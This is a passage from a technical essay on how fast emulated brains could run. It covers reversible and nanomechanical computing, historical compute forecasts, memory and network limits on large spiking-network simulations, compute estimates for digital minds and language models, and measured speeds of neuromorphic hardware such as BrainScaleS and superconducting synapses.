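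Reversible computing supports claims about throughput more than claims about speed. A large reversible machine could perform an enormous number of operations per joule, but every chain of steps would take longer. It would also need many more components for each unit of throughput, so it would be harder to fit into the volume of a brain. The DNA computer, though not fully reversible, similarly traded speed for efficiency.

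Drexler designed a machine between these extremes. According to Kurzweil, it computes by moving tiny rods on springs, and the rods holding intermediate results return to their starting positions after each calculation. A cubic centimetre holds 10¹² processors, which together perform 10²¹ calculations per second. In his 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimated that such computers could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, so 10²¹ instructions per second would take 100 kilowatts. The machine would do a million times as much computing as a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, on 5,000 times the power. Each instruction would use 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 34,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, so that limit does not rule the machine out.

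Ordinary chips still discard almost all the energy they use. Vaire Computing, which is developing reversible chips, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in an arithmetic circuit. This is still far from a reversible processor that can compete with a graphics chip.

### What became of molecular manufacturing

Drexler's calculations assume assemblers, machines that would build other machines by guiding individual molecules into position. His 10¹⁵ nanocomputers would contain about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single tool placing one atom per second would need more than 10¹⁵ years to build them, so he proposed assemblers that could first make copies of themselves.

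Nobody has built one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that an assembler's fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already build things in a programmed order. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in *A Matter of Size* that nobody could reliably predict the attainable speed, error rate or efficiency of molecular manufacturing.

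Researchers have achieved some of the steps on a very small scale. Kurzweil describes a 2002 memory device in which a scanning microscope added or removed one silicon atom in a block of twenty. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order. It worked far more slowly than a ribosome, which adds several amino acids per second.

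Nanotube electronics has also progressed more slowly than Kurzweil expected. In 2005 he thought researchers had already demonstrated all the major requirements for three-dimensional molecular computing. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) described a working 16-bit processor with about 14,000 nanotube transistors. Kurzweil's cubic inch would need 10¹⁵ times as many transistors, in about 2.5 million layers.

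## From operations per second to running speed and forecast dates

Dividing a computer's speed by the brain's gives a simple estimate of how fast an emulation would run:

speed-up factor = computer's FLOP/s ÷ brain's FLOP/s

If emulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the supercomputer El Capitan, with 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would run it 1,740 times faster than real time. If each neuron needs 10,000 compartments, emulating the brain takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the same machine would take more than 11 minutes to simulate each second of brain activity.

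Adding a price trend gives a date. Suppose the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every T years. It will match the brain after

years to wait = T × log₂(brain's FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s the sum buys today)

In 1998 a good desktop computer performed about 10⁹ instructions per second, and Moravec's estimate for the brain was 10¹⁴. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, which is about 17 years at one doubling a year and 33 years at one every two years. The number of doublings grows with the logarithm of the gap, so even large errors in the brain estimate move the date by a limited amount. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation, that adds about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year.

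### Forecast dates and their record

Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. In 2005 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by about 2010, and $1,000 computers to reach it around 2020. He expected the software to take longer and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists the earliest year in which a million-dollar supercomputer could run each type of emulation in real time. Its dates range from 2008 for neuron populations to 2111 for single molecules, which implies that computing power per dollar doubles about every 13 months.

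| Forecast | Computing power | Predicted year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions per second in a cheap machine | 2020s | About 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a $2,000 graphics card in 2025 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ per second in a supercomputer | About 2010 | 2011, in Japan's K computer |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ per second for $1,000 | About 2020 | About 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000 in 2020 |
| Roadmap, neuron populations | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $1 million | 2008 | Possible in 2008, but only at the peak speed of graphics cards |
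| Roadmap, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 | About 2026, and only with 4-bit numbers |
| Roadmap, electrophysiology | 10²² FLOP/s for $1 million | 2033 | About 2043 if chips keep improving at the recent rate |

Moravec's forecast did well because it required only 10¹⁴ operations per second. Kurzweil's required a hundred times more by about the same date, and the best graphics cards in 2020 fell short of that target by a factor of more than 200.

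How accurate the roadmap's forecasts have been depends on what counts as a million-dollar supercomputer. In 2008, Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it cost about $100 million. About 830 of that year's $300 graphics cards, costing $250,000 in total, had the same combined peak speed with 32-bit numbers. In 2022, Frontier became the first officially ranked machine to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at a cost of about $600 million. By 2026, 20 of Nvidia's Rubin chips could reach that speed with 4-bit numbers. They would cost $1 million if each chip cost $50,000, but 4 bits are probably too few to represent a neuron's voltage.

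The next milestone needs 10,000 times more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that peak chip performance has recently tripled every two years. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 17 years, if chips don't become more expensive.

All these dates account only for arithmetic speed, which can be misleading. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure for a whole brain. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published speeds for a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, which the RTX 4090 runs 3.7 times faster than real time. The model has only 77,000 very simple neurons, about a millionth of the number in a human brain.

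### Holding the synapses and reading them

A model of simple neurons needs so little arithmetic that the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory therefore limits an emulation in two ways. The machine needs enough memory to store every synapse, and it has to read the synapses fast enough for the emulation to run at the intended speed.

Take 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, or 100 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 holds 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so just storing the synapses takes

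10¹⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 1,250 chips

A time-stepped program that reads every synapse each millisecond has to read 10¹⁷ bytes for each second of brain activity. To do this in real time, it needs

10¹⁷ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 30,000 chips

At one spike per second, an event-driven program reads only 10¹⁴ bytes per second. Thirty chips have enough bandwidth for that, but the program still needs 1,250 chips to hold the data.

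The same calculation works for newer chips, such as the LX2, the processor in the Shenzhen supercomputer LineShine. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the brain simulation in *CerebroSim* on LineShine. The table includes only the LX2's fast memory. The last column is for a machine with just enough chips to hold the synapses.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Chips to hold the synapses | Chips to read all of them each millisecond | Chips to read them at 1 Hz | Highest event-driven speed-up |
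|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 1,250 | 30,000 | 30 | 42 |
| LX2 | 32 GB | 4 TB | 3,125 | 25,000 | 25 | 125 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 8 TB | 350 | 12,500 | 13 | 28 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB | 350 | 4,500 | 5 | 76 |

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so by the simple conversion, 1,250 of them would run a brain emulation that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at about 1,200 times real time. Memory bandwidth limits them to 42 times real time with an event-driven program and 0.04 times real time with a time-stepped one. Blackwell Ultra chips do far more arithmetic than H100s, but memory bandwidth limits a machine built from them to a lower speed, because their memory capacity grew more than their bandwidth did.

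An engineer can get around this by using more chips and leaving most of their memory empty. At one spike per second, a thousandfold speedup would take 30,000 H100s. A millionfold speedup would take 30 million, each holding about 3 megabytes of synapses.

Both assumptions behind these figures are generous. One byte is enough for a synapse's strength but leaves no room to record which neuron it connects to. Schöfmann and colleagues use seven bytes: four for the strength, one for the delay and two for the target. At seven bytes per synapse, storage alone takes 8,750 H100s.

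The event-driven figures also assume that every byte the chip fetches is useful. Memory chips deliver data in blocks, typically of 32 bytes or more, so little is wasted if a spike's synapses are stored next to each other. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 86 billion neurons, each neuron has about 1,200 outgoing connections. If these were spread at random over 1,250 chips, each chip would hold about one of them. Each spike would then make hundreds of chips fetch 32 bytes to use one byte, and running in real time would take the bandwidth of about 950 H100s instead of 30. Real brains have many local connections, so a program that places neighbouring neurons on the same chip would waste less.

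Feng and colleagues avoid storing most synapses. A random-number generator chose the connections in their model, so whenever a neuron fires, the program can restart the generator from the same seed and get the same synapses. In a test on part of the model, this cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method suits a statistical model of a brain, but it could not reproduce a particular person's memories, because learning sets the strengths of real synapses and no short seed would regenerate them.

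Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that handling synapses with event-driven programs lowers the computing power needed for a whole brain by a few powers of ten. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, because keeping track of the events then takes a lot of computation. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to handle this way because their ion channels change continuously.

Memory also affects the forecast dates, because a date based on the price of a FLOP is too early if something else limits the speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, arithmetic speed has improved by a factor of 3 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years for arithmetic, 29 for memory bandwidth and 41 for the links. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan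 does 42,400 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

### Waiting for the network

Most simulators advance in small steps and exchange spikes between processors at regular intervals. The interval can't be longer than the shortest delay between neurons on different processors, or some spikes would arrive too late. The limit that signal travel sets on speed therefore depends on the shortest delay:

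speed-up factor ≤ shortest delay in the model ÷ time to exchange spikes

The standard cortical model has delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one link between nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. If every exchange took one crossing and the computing took no time, the speed-up factor could not exceed 93. With three crossings, the limit would be 31. Neuroscientists who build these models would like a factor of 100, but that would leave one microsecond for each step, which is less than a single crossing takes.

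Small messages slow communication further. In the whole-brain model of Feng and colleagues, the average spike message is 357 bytes, while network links usually need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Sent one at a time, these messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Their program bundles messages that are going the same way and forwards them through intermediate nodes.

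The program also takes advantage of the brain's signal delays. Because the simulated axons are long, the average spike has 76 time steps to reach its destination. The program sends urgent spikes first and sends the rest while the processors work on the next steps. The whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast this way as with standard communication routines.

So the shortest delay is a strict limit only for neurons that are close together in the brain but far apart in the machine. A careful layout can make such pairs rare, but it can't remove them from a model like the standard cortical one, whose random connections form no local groups for the program to use.

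### How fast simulations have run

In 2005 Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network of 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. The simulation took 50 days on 27 processors running at 3 GHz, a speed-up factor of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. He counted 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, so the neurons needed 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. At one operation per clock cycle, the processors could have done that in four and a half hours. The synapses took up the remaining time. He had nowhere to store them, so the program regenerated them at every step.

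The best-documented speeds for a model with as many neurons as a human brain come from a Chinese project. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired at about 7 Hz, 78.8 seconds at 15 Hz and 118.8 seconds at 30 Hz.

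These firing rates are well above the likely average in a real brain, but a lower rate would not have made the run much faster. A straight line through the fastest and slowest results suggests that about 49 of the 65 seconds did not depend on the firing rate, so the run would still have taken about 51 seconds at 1 Hz. At 7 Hz each graphics processor handled about 370 million synaptic events per second, while processors of this kind perform trillions of arithmetic operations per second.

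Feng and colleagues simulated the same number of neurons with twice as many synapses, about 100 trillion, on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. The neurons are integrate-and-fire models, and the synapses never change. The machine sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 1.1% of those nodes' peak speed. The main stage took about 50 minutes, but the paper does not give how much brain activity this covered, so the speed-up factor is unknown.

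Their tests show how much extra hardware helps. When the machine grew from 144 nodes to 18,432 and the model grew in proportion, the main stage remained 91% as efficient. The extra nodes increased throughput, running a larger brain at nearly the same speed. Running a brain of fixed size faster is harder. Using four times as many nodes made the whole brain run 3.8 times as fast, but using eight times as many made half a brain run only 5.7 times as fast, because the computing finished before the communication between nodes did.

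More detailed neuron models need far more arithmetic per neuron. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a biophysically detailed model with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation ran on 145,728 nodes at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron, nearly 3,000 times as much as in Feng and colleagues' own model. The difference gives an idea of how much the choice of neuron model affects the computing power used in practice, though neither figure is a requirement for running in real time.

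Only small models have run faster than real time. The standard cortical model has 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses, and several groups have competed to speed it up. (The neuromorphic machines in this competition come later.)

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10¹¹ | Almost 10¹⁵ | 27 processors | 0.00000023 |
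| *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 30 Hz | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 14,012 graphics processors | 0.008 |
| The same model, 7 Hz | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 14,012 graphics processors | 0.015 |
| Cortical model, 2018 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 12 nodes with ordinary processors | 0.4 |
| Cortical model, 2022 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 nodes with ordinary processors | 1.9 |
| Cortical model, 2023 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 1 graphics card | 3.7 |
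| Cortical model, 2023 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 20 |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, 2026 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, 2026 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 8 Graphcore chips | 15.6 |

The speed record rose by only 11% between 2023 and 2026, though the newer machine is easier to reprogram. Schöfmann and colleagues used AI chips made by Graphcore, each with 1,472 small cores that have their own fast memory, which avoids the slow access to external memory that limits graphics cards. At 22.7 times real time, a day of simulated activity takes about an hour, which makes it practical to study slow changes such as learning. The researchers checked that firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations between neurons matched those from an established simulator.

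Even so, the simple conversion is wrong by a factor of about a hundred here. The model needs about 4.8 × 10⁹ operations for each second of activity, counting five per neuron per step and one per synaptic event. The four chips have 5,888 cores running at 1.85 GHz, so at just one operation per core per cycle they could perform 1.1 × 10¹³ per second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a speed of about 2,300 times real time.

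Most of the lost time goes to delivering spikes. Each 0.1-millisecond step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 clock cycles, and updating the neurons is the smallest part of it. The work is also divided unevenly among threads, the tasks that each core runs six at a time. An average thread handles 2.7 active synapses per step, but the busiest of the 35,328 threads handles about 18, and all the others have to wait for it.

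Adding chips made the simulation slower. With eight chips, each step took 6.4 microseconds because the signals had further to go, even though each core had less to compute. Larger models should benefit more from extra chips, as Feng and colleagues found, but each Graphcore chip has only about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, so 10¹⁴ synapses in the same format would take roughly 1.3 million chips. If that machine needed one LineShine crossing per step on top of the 4.4 microseconds, the factor would fall from 22.7 to about 18.

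None of these large runs emulates a particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons each region has and how strongly regions connect, but assigned the individual connections at random. The Chinese project adjusted its model to match brain scans, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports a correlation above 0.65 with a real brain's responses in a visual task. Scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so many different networks could fit them equally well. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a German team has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cortex. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex commented that researchers can make brain-sized simulations but can't simulate the brain itself.

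Hardware may therefore no longer determine when emulation arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues think a large cluster may be able to emulate a human brain in real time in the not-too-distant future, for models with at most a few compartments per neuron. Getting the data is harder. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain's wiring would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the results. The essay argues that better microscopy, protein labels and automated checking have since reduced this to about five years and $100 million. At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost over $100 billion, because it has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. The essay expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades.

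### The 10¹⁵ figure in forecasts about AI

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s now matters more to forecasts about AI than to plans for emulation. Forecasters use it to calculate how many digital workers or minds a given stock of computer chips could run.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of automation that needs such a conversion. Investment in chips and research raises the supply of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The model uses the compute available for training and running AI to calculate what share of economic tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" there are to do them. Their output then pays for more chips.

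In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. One of his methods starts with demand for uses such as virtual friends and office workers. The other projects the supply of AI chips, assumes some share of them runs digital minds, and converts that computing power into a number of individuals. Together, the two methods suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that spans several powers of ten.

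An error in the conversion figure changes the number of minds in proportion. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size at which xAI's Colossus began, at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That is enough for 100,000 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ allows anything from 1,000 to 10 million. Forecast dates are less sensitive to such errors. If arithmetic performance improves threefold every two years, a hundredfold error moves the date at which a given number of minds becomes possible by about eight years.

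Shiller's results depend less on this figure than one might expect, because he thinks demand will probably limit the number of digital minds before computing power does. He also points out that one AI model on one cluster could hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. The number of minds in that case depends on how one counts them, which can't be determined from an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

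Language models give a more direct test of the figure. A model performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number set in training) for each token it produces. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token:

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 50 tokens per second = 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s

Processing long texts adds to this, but the total for one conversation is near or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Running a hundred copies at once on the same problem would take 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, still less than 10¹⁵. One of Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do is write working programs for complex problems within an hour, and language models now do this for many such problems.

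For such tasks, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s looks sufficient and perhaps generous. The evidence covers only what AI systems can do, so it doesn't show how much computation the brain's other abilities need, such as controlling a body in unfamiliar surroundings or learning a skill from a few examples. Training also took far more computation than any single conversation. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about a century to do that much computation.

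Hardware alone was not enough to produce these abilities. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005, so a supercomputer could reach Moravec's figure for the whole brain some 15 years before language models could write useful programs. Researchers first had to find the right kind of network and train it on enough text. A task-matching estimate can therefore be used to predict when hardware will be sufficient, but not when researchers will develop the software.

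## Measured speeds of neuromorphic chips and artificial synapses

Conventional processors have run a model of one square millimetre of cortex about 23 times faster than real time. Neuromorphic hardware has run smaller networks 10,000 times faster than real time, and some single artificial synapses respond to pulses a few billionths of a second long.

### Artificial synapses tested one at a time

In 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an artificial synapse that could fire a billion times per second, 20 million times as fast as a brain cell, which fires 50 times per second. Like Bostrom's ratio, this figure compares individual components.

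The device is a Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. A small current crosses the barrier without any voltage. When the current exceeds a certain level, called the critical current, the junction produces a rapid series of voltage spikes. Schneider, Donnelly and colleagues (2018), in *Ultralow power artificial synapses using nanotextured magnetic Josephson junctions*, filled the barrier with tiny magnetic clusters of manganese. Pulses of current line up the clusters, which lowers the critical current and makes the junction fire more easily. The critical current therefore acts as a synaptic weight.

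The researchers did not time individual spikes. They measured the voltage averaged over time, and the separate spikes in their paper come from a simulation. The average is still good evidence of the firing rate, because every spike from a Josephson junction has the same area, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds:

firing rate = average voltage ÷ (2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵)

An average voltage of about 2 microvolts corresponds to a billion spikes per second, but it doesn't measure how quickly the device responds to a single incoming spike.

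The junction works at 2 to 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. IEEE Spectrum reports that changing its strength takes at least 3 attojoules (3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), while each spike it produces carries less than 1 attojoule. One artificial neuron therefore could not train the next, so the researchers had to supply the learning pulses and a small magnetic field from outside. They simulated a simple neural network but had not built one.

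Each junction is also 10 micrometres across, 20 to 50 times as wide as a real synapse. Side by side, 10¹⁴ of them would cover a hectare, although NIST says engineers could stack them in layers. Signal travel time would limit a flat machine of that size to a speed-up factor of 84,000.

In *Synaptic weighting in single flux quantum neuromorphic computing*, Schneider, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) tested four circuits, each with one synapse and one output device. They used ordinary junctions in place of the magnetic ones and fed in steady currents instead of spikes. The measurements agreed reasonably well with simulations. The junctions had a natural frequency of about 2,000 GHz, but the rest of the circuit limited some of them to about 30 GHz. In simulations, the synapse had its full range of strengths only up to about 3 GHz. A component can therefore lose most of its speed in even a very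 small circuit.

*Learning dynamics on the picosecond timescale in a superconducting synapse structure* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers connected a superconducting synapse to a Josephson-junction neuron. The synapse's strength changed with the neuron's firing rate and with the delay between two pulses, as it does in some living synapses. The researchers inferred picosecond events from average voltages measured over milliseconds.

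Onen, Emond and colleagues at MIT built an artificial synapse that works at room temperature (*Nanosecond protonic programmable resistors for analog deep learning*, 2022). It stores a synaptic weight as the electrical conductance of a strip of tungsten oxide. A voltage pulse pushes protons through a thin layer of glass into the strip, which then conducts better. A pulse in the other direction pulls the protons out.

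The device is fast because the voltage across the glass is so high. Protons move through glass by hopping between sites, and a strong electric field lowers the energy barrier for each hop. In the researchers' model, the flow of protons is proportional to

sinh(qaV / 2kTd)

where q is the proton's charge, a is the length of a hop (0.56 nanometres), V is the voltage and d is the thickness of the glass. With 10 nanometres of glass at room temperature, raising the voltage from 1 to 10 volts speeds up the protons about 19,000 times. Neurons can't use such voltages, because water breaks down above 1.23 volts.

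Onen and colleagues changed the conductance with 5-nanosecond pulses, first 1,000 in one direction and then 1,000 in the other. After each pulse, they spent about a second measuring the result. An endurance test of 100,000 pulses took 30 hours, or about one pulse per second. The 5 nanoseconds therefore covers only the pulse that changes the weight, and excludes the time needed to read it or pass on a signal.

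MIT News described the device as about a million times faster than the synapses in the human brain. The paper's figure is at least 10,000 times. Dividing a millisecond, the usual figure for a synapse's response, by the device's 5 nanoseconds gives 200,000, but this compares the time the device takes to change a weight with the time a synapse takes to transmit a signal. Lasting changes in living synapses take seconds or longer, so the ratio for learning would be much higher. The experiment did not measure how fast the device can transmit signals.

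The researchers tested the devices individually, and MIT News lists arrays as a next step for study. They designed the synapse for training ordinary neural networks, where a weight doesn't have to last long. They showed that the synapse holds its value for about 100 seconds, which would be 11 days of brain time in a machine running 10,000 times faster than a brain.

### How analog circuits speed up a whole network

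A digital program calculates a neuron's voltage at each step. An analog neuromorphic chip has a real voltage on a real capacitor, which rises and falls as a neuron's voltage does. The simplest version follows the same equation as a neuron with a leaky membrane:

C dV/dt = g(E − V) + I

C is the capacitance, V the voltage, g the conductance through which charge leaks away, E the resting voltage and I the current from the synapses. Without input, the voltage covers 63% of the remaining distance to its resting value in each time constant, which is

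τ = C / g

The time constant τ of a living neuron is often 10 to 20 milliseconds. On a chip, a 2-picofarad capacitor with a conductance of 1 microsiemens has a time constant of 2 microseconds. If those 2 microseconds represent 20 milliseconds of brain time, the circuit runs 10,000 times faster than the neuron.

A whole network speeds up in the same way if every process in it becomes faster by the same factor. For a 10,000-fold speedup, synaptic inputs must fade and neurons must recover from spikes 10,000 times faster, and signal delays must be 10,000 times shorter. Apart from noise and imperfections in the circuits, the chip then produces the same pattern of spikes as the model's equations, 10,000 times faster. If one process cannot speed up as much as the others, the network's behaviour may change.

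*Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) gives the time constants for a chip that runs 1,000 times faster than biology. A spike produces a 4-nanosecond current pulse at the synapse. The resulting input fades with a time constant of roughly 4 microseconds, and the neuron's voltage with one of roughly 40 microseconds. These represent 4 and 40 milliseconds in a brain.

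Analog silicon circuits are easier to build for high speeds than for real time. A time constant of 20 milliseconds with a 2-picofarad capacitor requires a conductance of 0.1 nanosiemens, which is hard to set accurately. Transistors that carry larger currents are easier to match with one another. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the designers of the European BrainScaleS machine chose larger currents to improve precision, which also made the circuits 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biology.

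### From FACETS to BrainScaleS

BrainScaleS grew out of FACETS, a European research project that began in 2005. The FACETS prototype chip, called Spikey, had 384 neurons and about 100,000 synapses. It ran up to 100,000 times faster than real time, which would reduce a day of brain activity to about a second.

The first full BrainScaleS machine is much larger and usually runs 10,000 times faster than real time. The BrainScaleS team wires together the 384 chips on a 20-centimetre silicon wafer instead of cutting them apart, as manufacturers normally do. Each wafer has up to about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes an installation with 20 wafers.

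A wafer holds its maximum number of neurons only if each has few inputs. A single neuron circuit has about 220 synapses. Users can join circuits to give a neuron more inputs, up to about 14,000 according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), but each circuit added to a neuron means one fewer separate neuron. If every neuron had 10,000 synapses, as in the human cortex, a wafer would hold 4,300 neurons. A human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2.3 million wafers.

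A real network fits on the hardware even less well. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the standard cortical model on one wafer, but they had to shrink it from about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses. The small version used less than 6% of the wafer's synapse circuits. It could not use more because the wafer has a limited number of routes between neurons, the researchers had to join many neuron circuits, and the software that assigns neurons to circuits doesn't find the best arrangement.

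Schmidt and colleagues strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the missing ones. They also lengthened some synaptic time constants that were too short for the hardware. Firing rates were then similar to those in a digital simulation of the same reduced network. After 53 minutes the wafer had produced more than a year of activity, and the network was still stable. But its synapses could not change, so it did not learn during the run.

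*Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) examines the routing problem with randomly connected networks. It gives ways to calculate the largest network that fits without losing synapses and to estimate how many synapses a denser network will lose.

The current version, BrainScaleS-2, runs only 1,000 times faster than real time, so each generation since Spikey has run about ten times slower than the last. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes a single chip with 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses, enough for 13 neurons with 10,000 inputs each. Schemmel and colleagues planned to connect hundreds of wafers of this design, but Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2024 that work on scaling it up was still in progress.

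### Getting spikes in and out, and learning at high speed

An accelerated network also sends spikes more often. One of Schmidt and colleagues' networks had 2,083 neurons. At an average of 30 spikes per second of brain time, these neurons together produce

2,083 × 30 × 10,000 ≈ 625 million spikes per second

The wafer could pass this many spikes between its own neurons, but the links to outside computers could not carry them all. At higher firing rates, the researchers recorded only 30 neurons. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) studies these links, which also carry input and configuration data to the wafer.

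The rate of incoming spikes also limits how fast BrainScaleS-2 can run. Each row of synapses can receive one spike every 8 nanoseconds, or 125 million per second, and up to 64 sending neurons share a row. With 64 senders, each can fire nearly 2,000 times per second of brain time at a speed-up factor of 1,000. That limit falls to 195 at a factor of 10,000, and would be about two at a million, which is too low for many active neurons. To run a million times faster than the brain, the chip would need rows that accept spikes faster or fewer neurons sharing each row.

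Setting up an experiment takes time as well. Loading a network onto the BrainScaleS wafer for the first time takes about a minute. After that, changing the inputs or weights and running 10 seconds of brain activity takes about 10 seconds, although the activity itself lasts only a millisecond. For such short runs, the machine is no faster than real time. If the overhead stays at 10 seconds, the overall factor for T seconds of brain activity is

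T / (10 + T/10,000)

The machine reaches half its rated speed only when a run covers 100,000 seconds of brain activity, or about 28 hours. It is best suited to long experiments that need little contact with the outside world.

Learning was the main weakness of the first BrainScaleS machine, according to Schemmel and colleagues. Its synapses had a fixed learning rule based on the time between spikes, and the chip had no room for the digital circuits that other rules needed. The smaller transistors in BrainScaleS-2 made room for processors that researchers can program with their own rules. Analog sensors at each synapse measure spike timing, and the processors read the sensors and update the weights. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) describes five experiments on the new design.

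These processors have to keep up with the neurons. If a learning rule updates every synapse once per second of brain time, the processors have one millisecond to finish each round of updates at a speed-up factor of 1,000. They would have 0.1 milliseconds at 10,000 and one microsecond at a million. A rule that needs a lot of calculation can therefore limit the speed of the whole system, even if the analog neurons could run faster.

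### Machines for real time

Many neuromorphic machines are designed to run in real time so that they can control robots or respond to sensors. Neurogrid, which Kwabena Boahen's group at Stanford presented in 2014, has about a million analog neurons on 16 chips and uses 3 watts. Groups of neurons share circuits, so it can model billions of synaptic connections without a separate circuit for each one.

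Neurogrid runs in real time, so its speed-up factor relative to a brain is 1. News reports described it as 9,000 times faster, which is roughly how it compares with a cortex simulation on a personal computer. Boahen's group had compared a mouse's cortex with a PC simulating a cortex of 2.5 million neurons, and the PC ran 9,000 times slower and used 40,000 times as much power.

SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, runs ordinary software on about a million small processor cores. The software can use almost any neuron model, and users can slow the machine down when a network is too demanding. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2018 SpiNNaker ran the standard cortical model 20 times slower than real time, because the software divided the neurons poorly among the cores. A year later, it reached real time with better software and twice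 as many boards, using the same type of chip.

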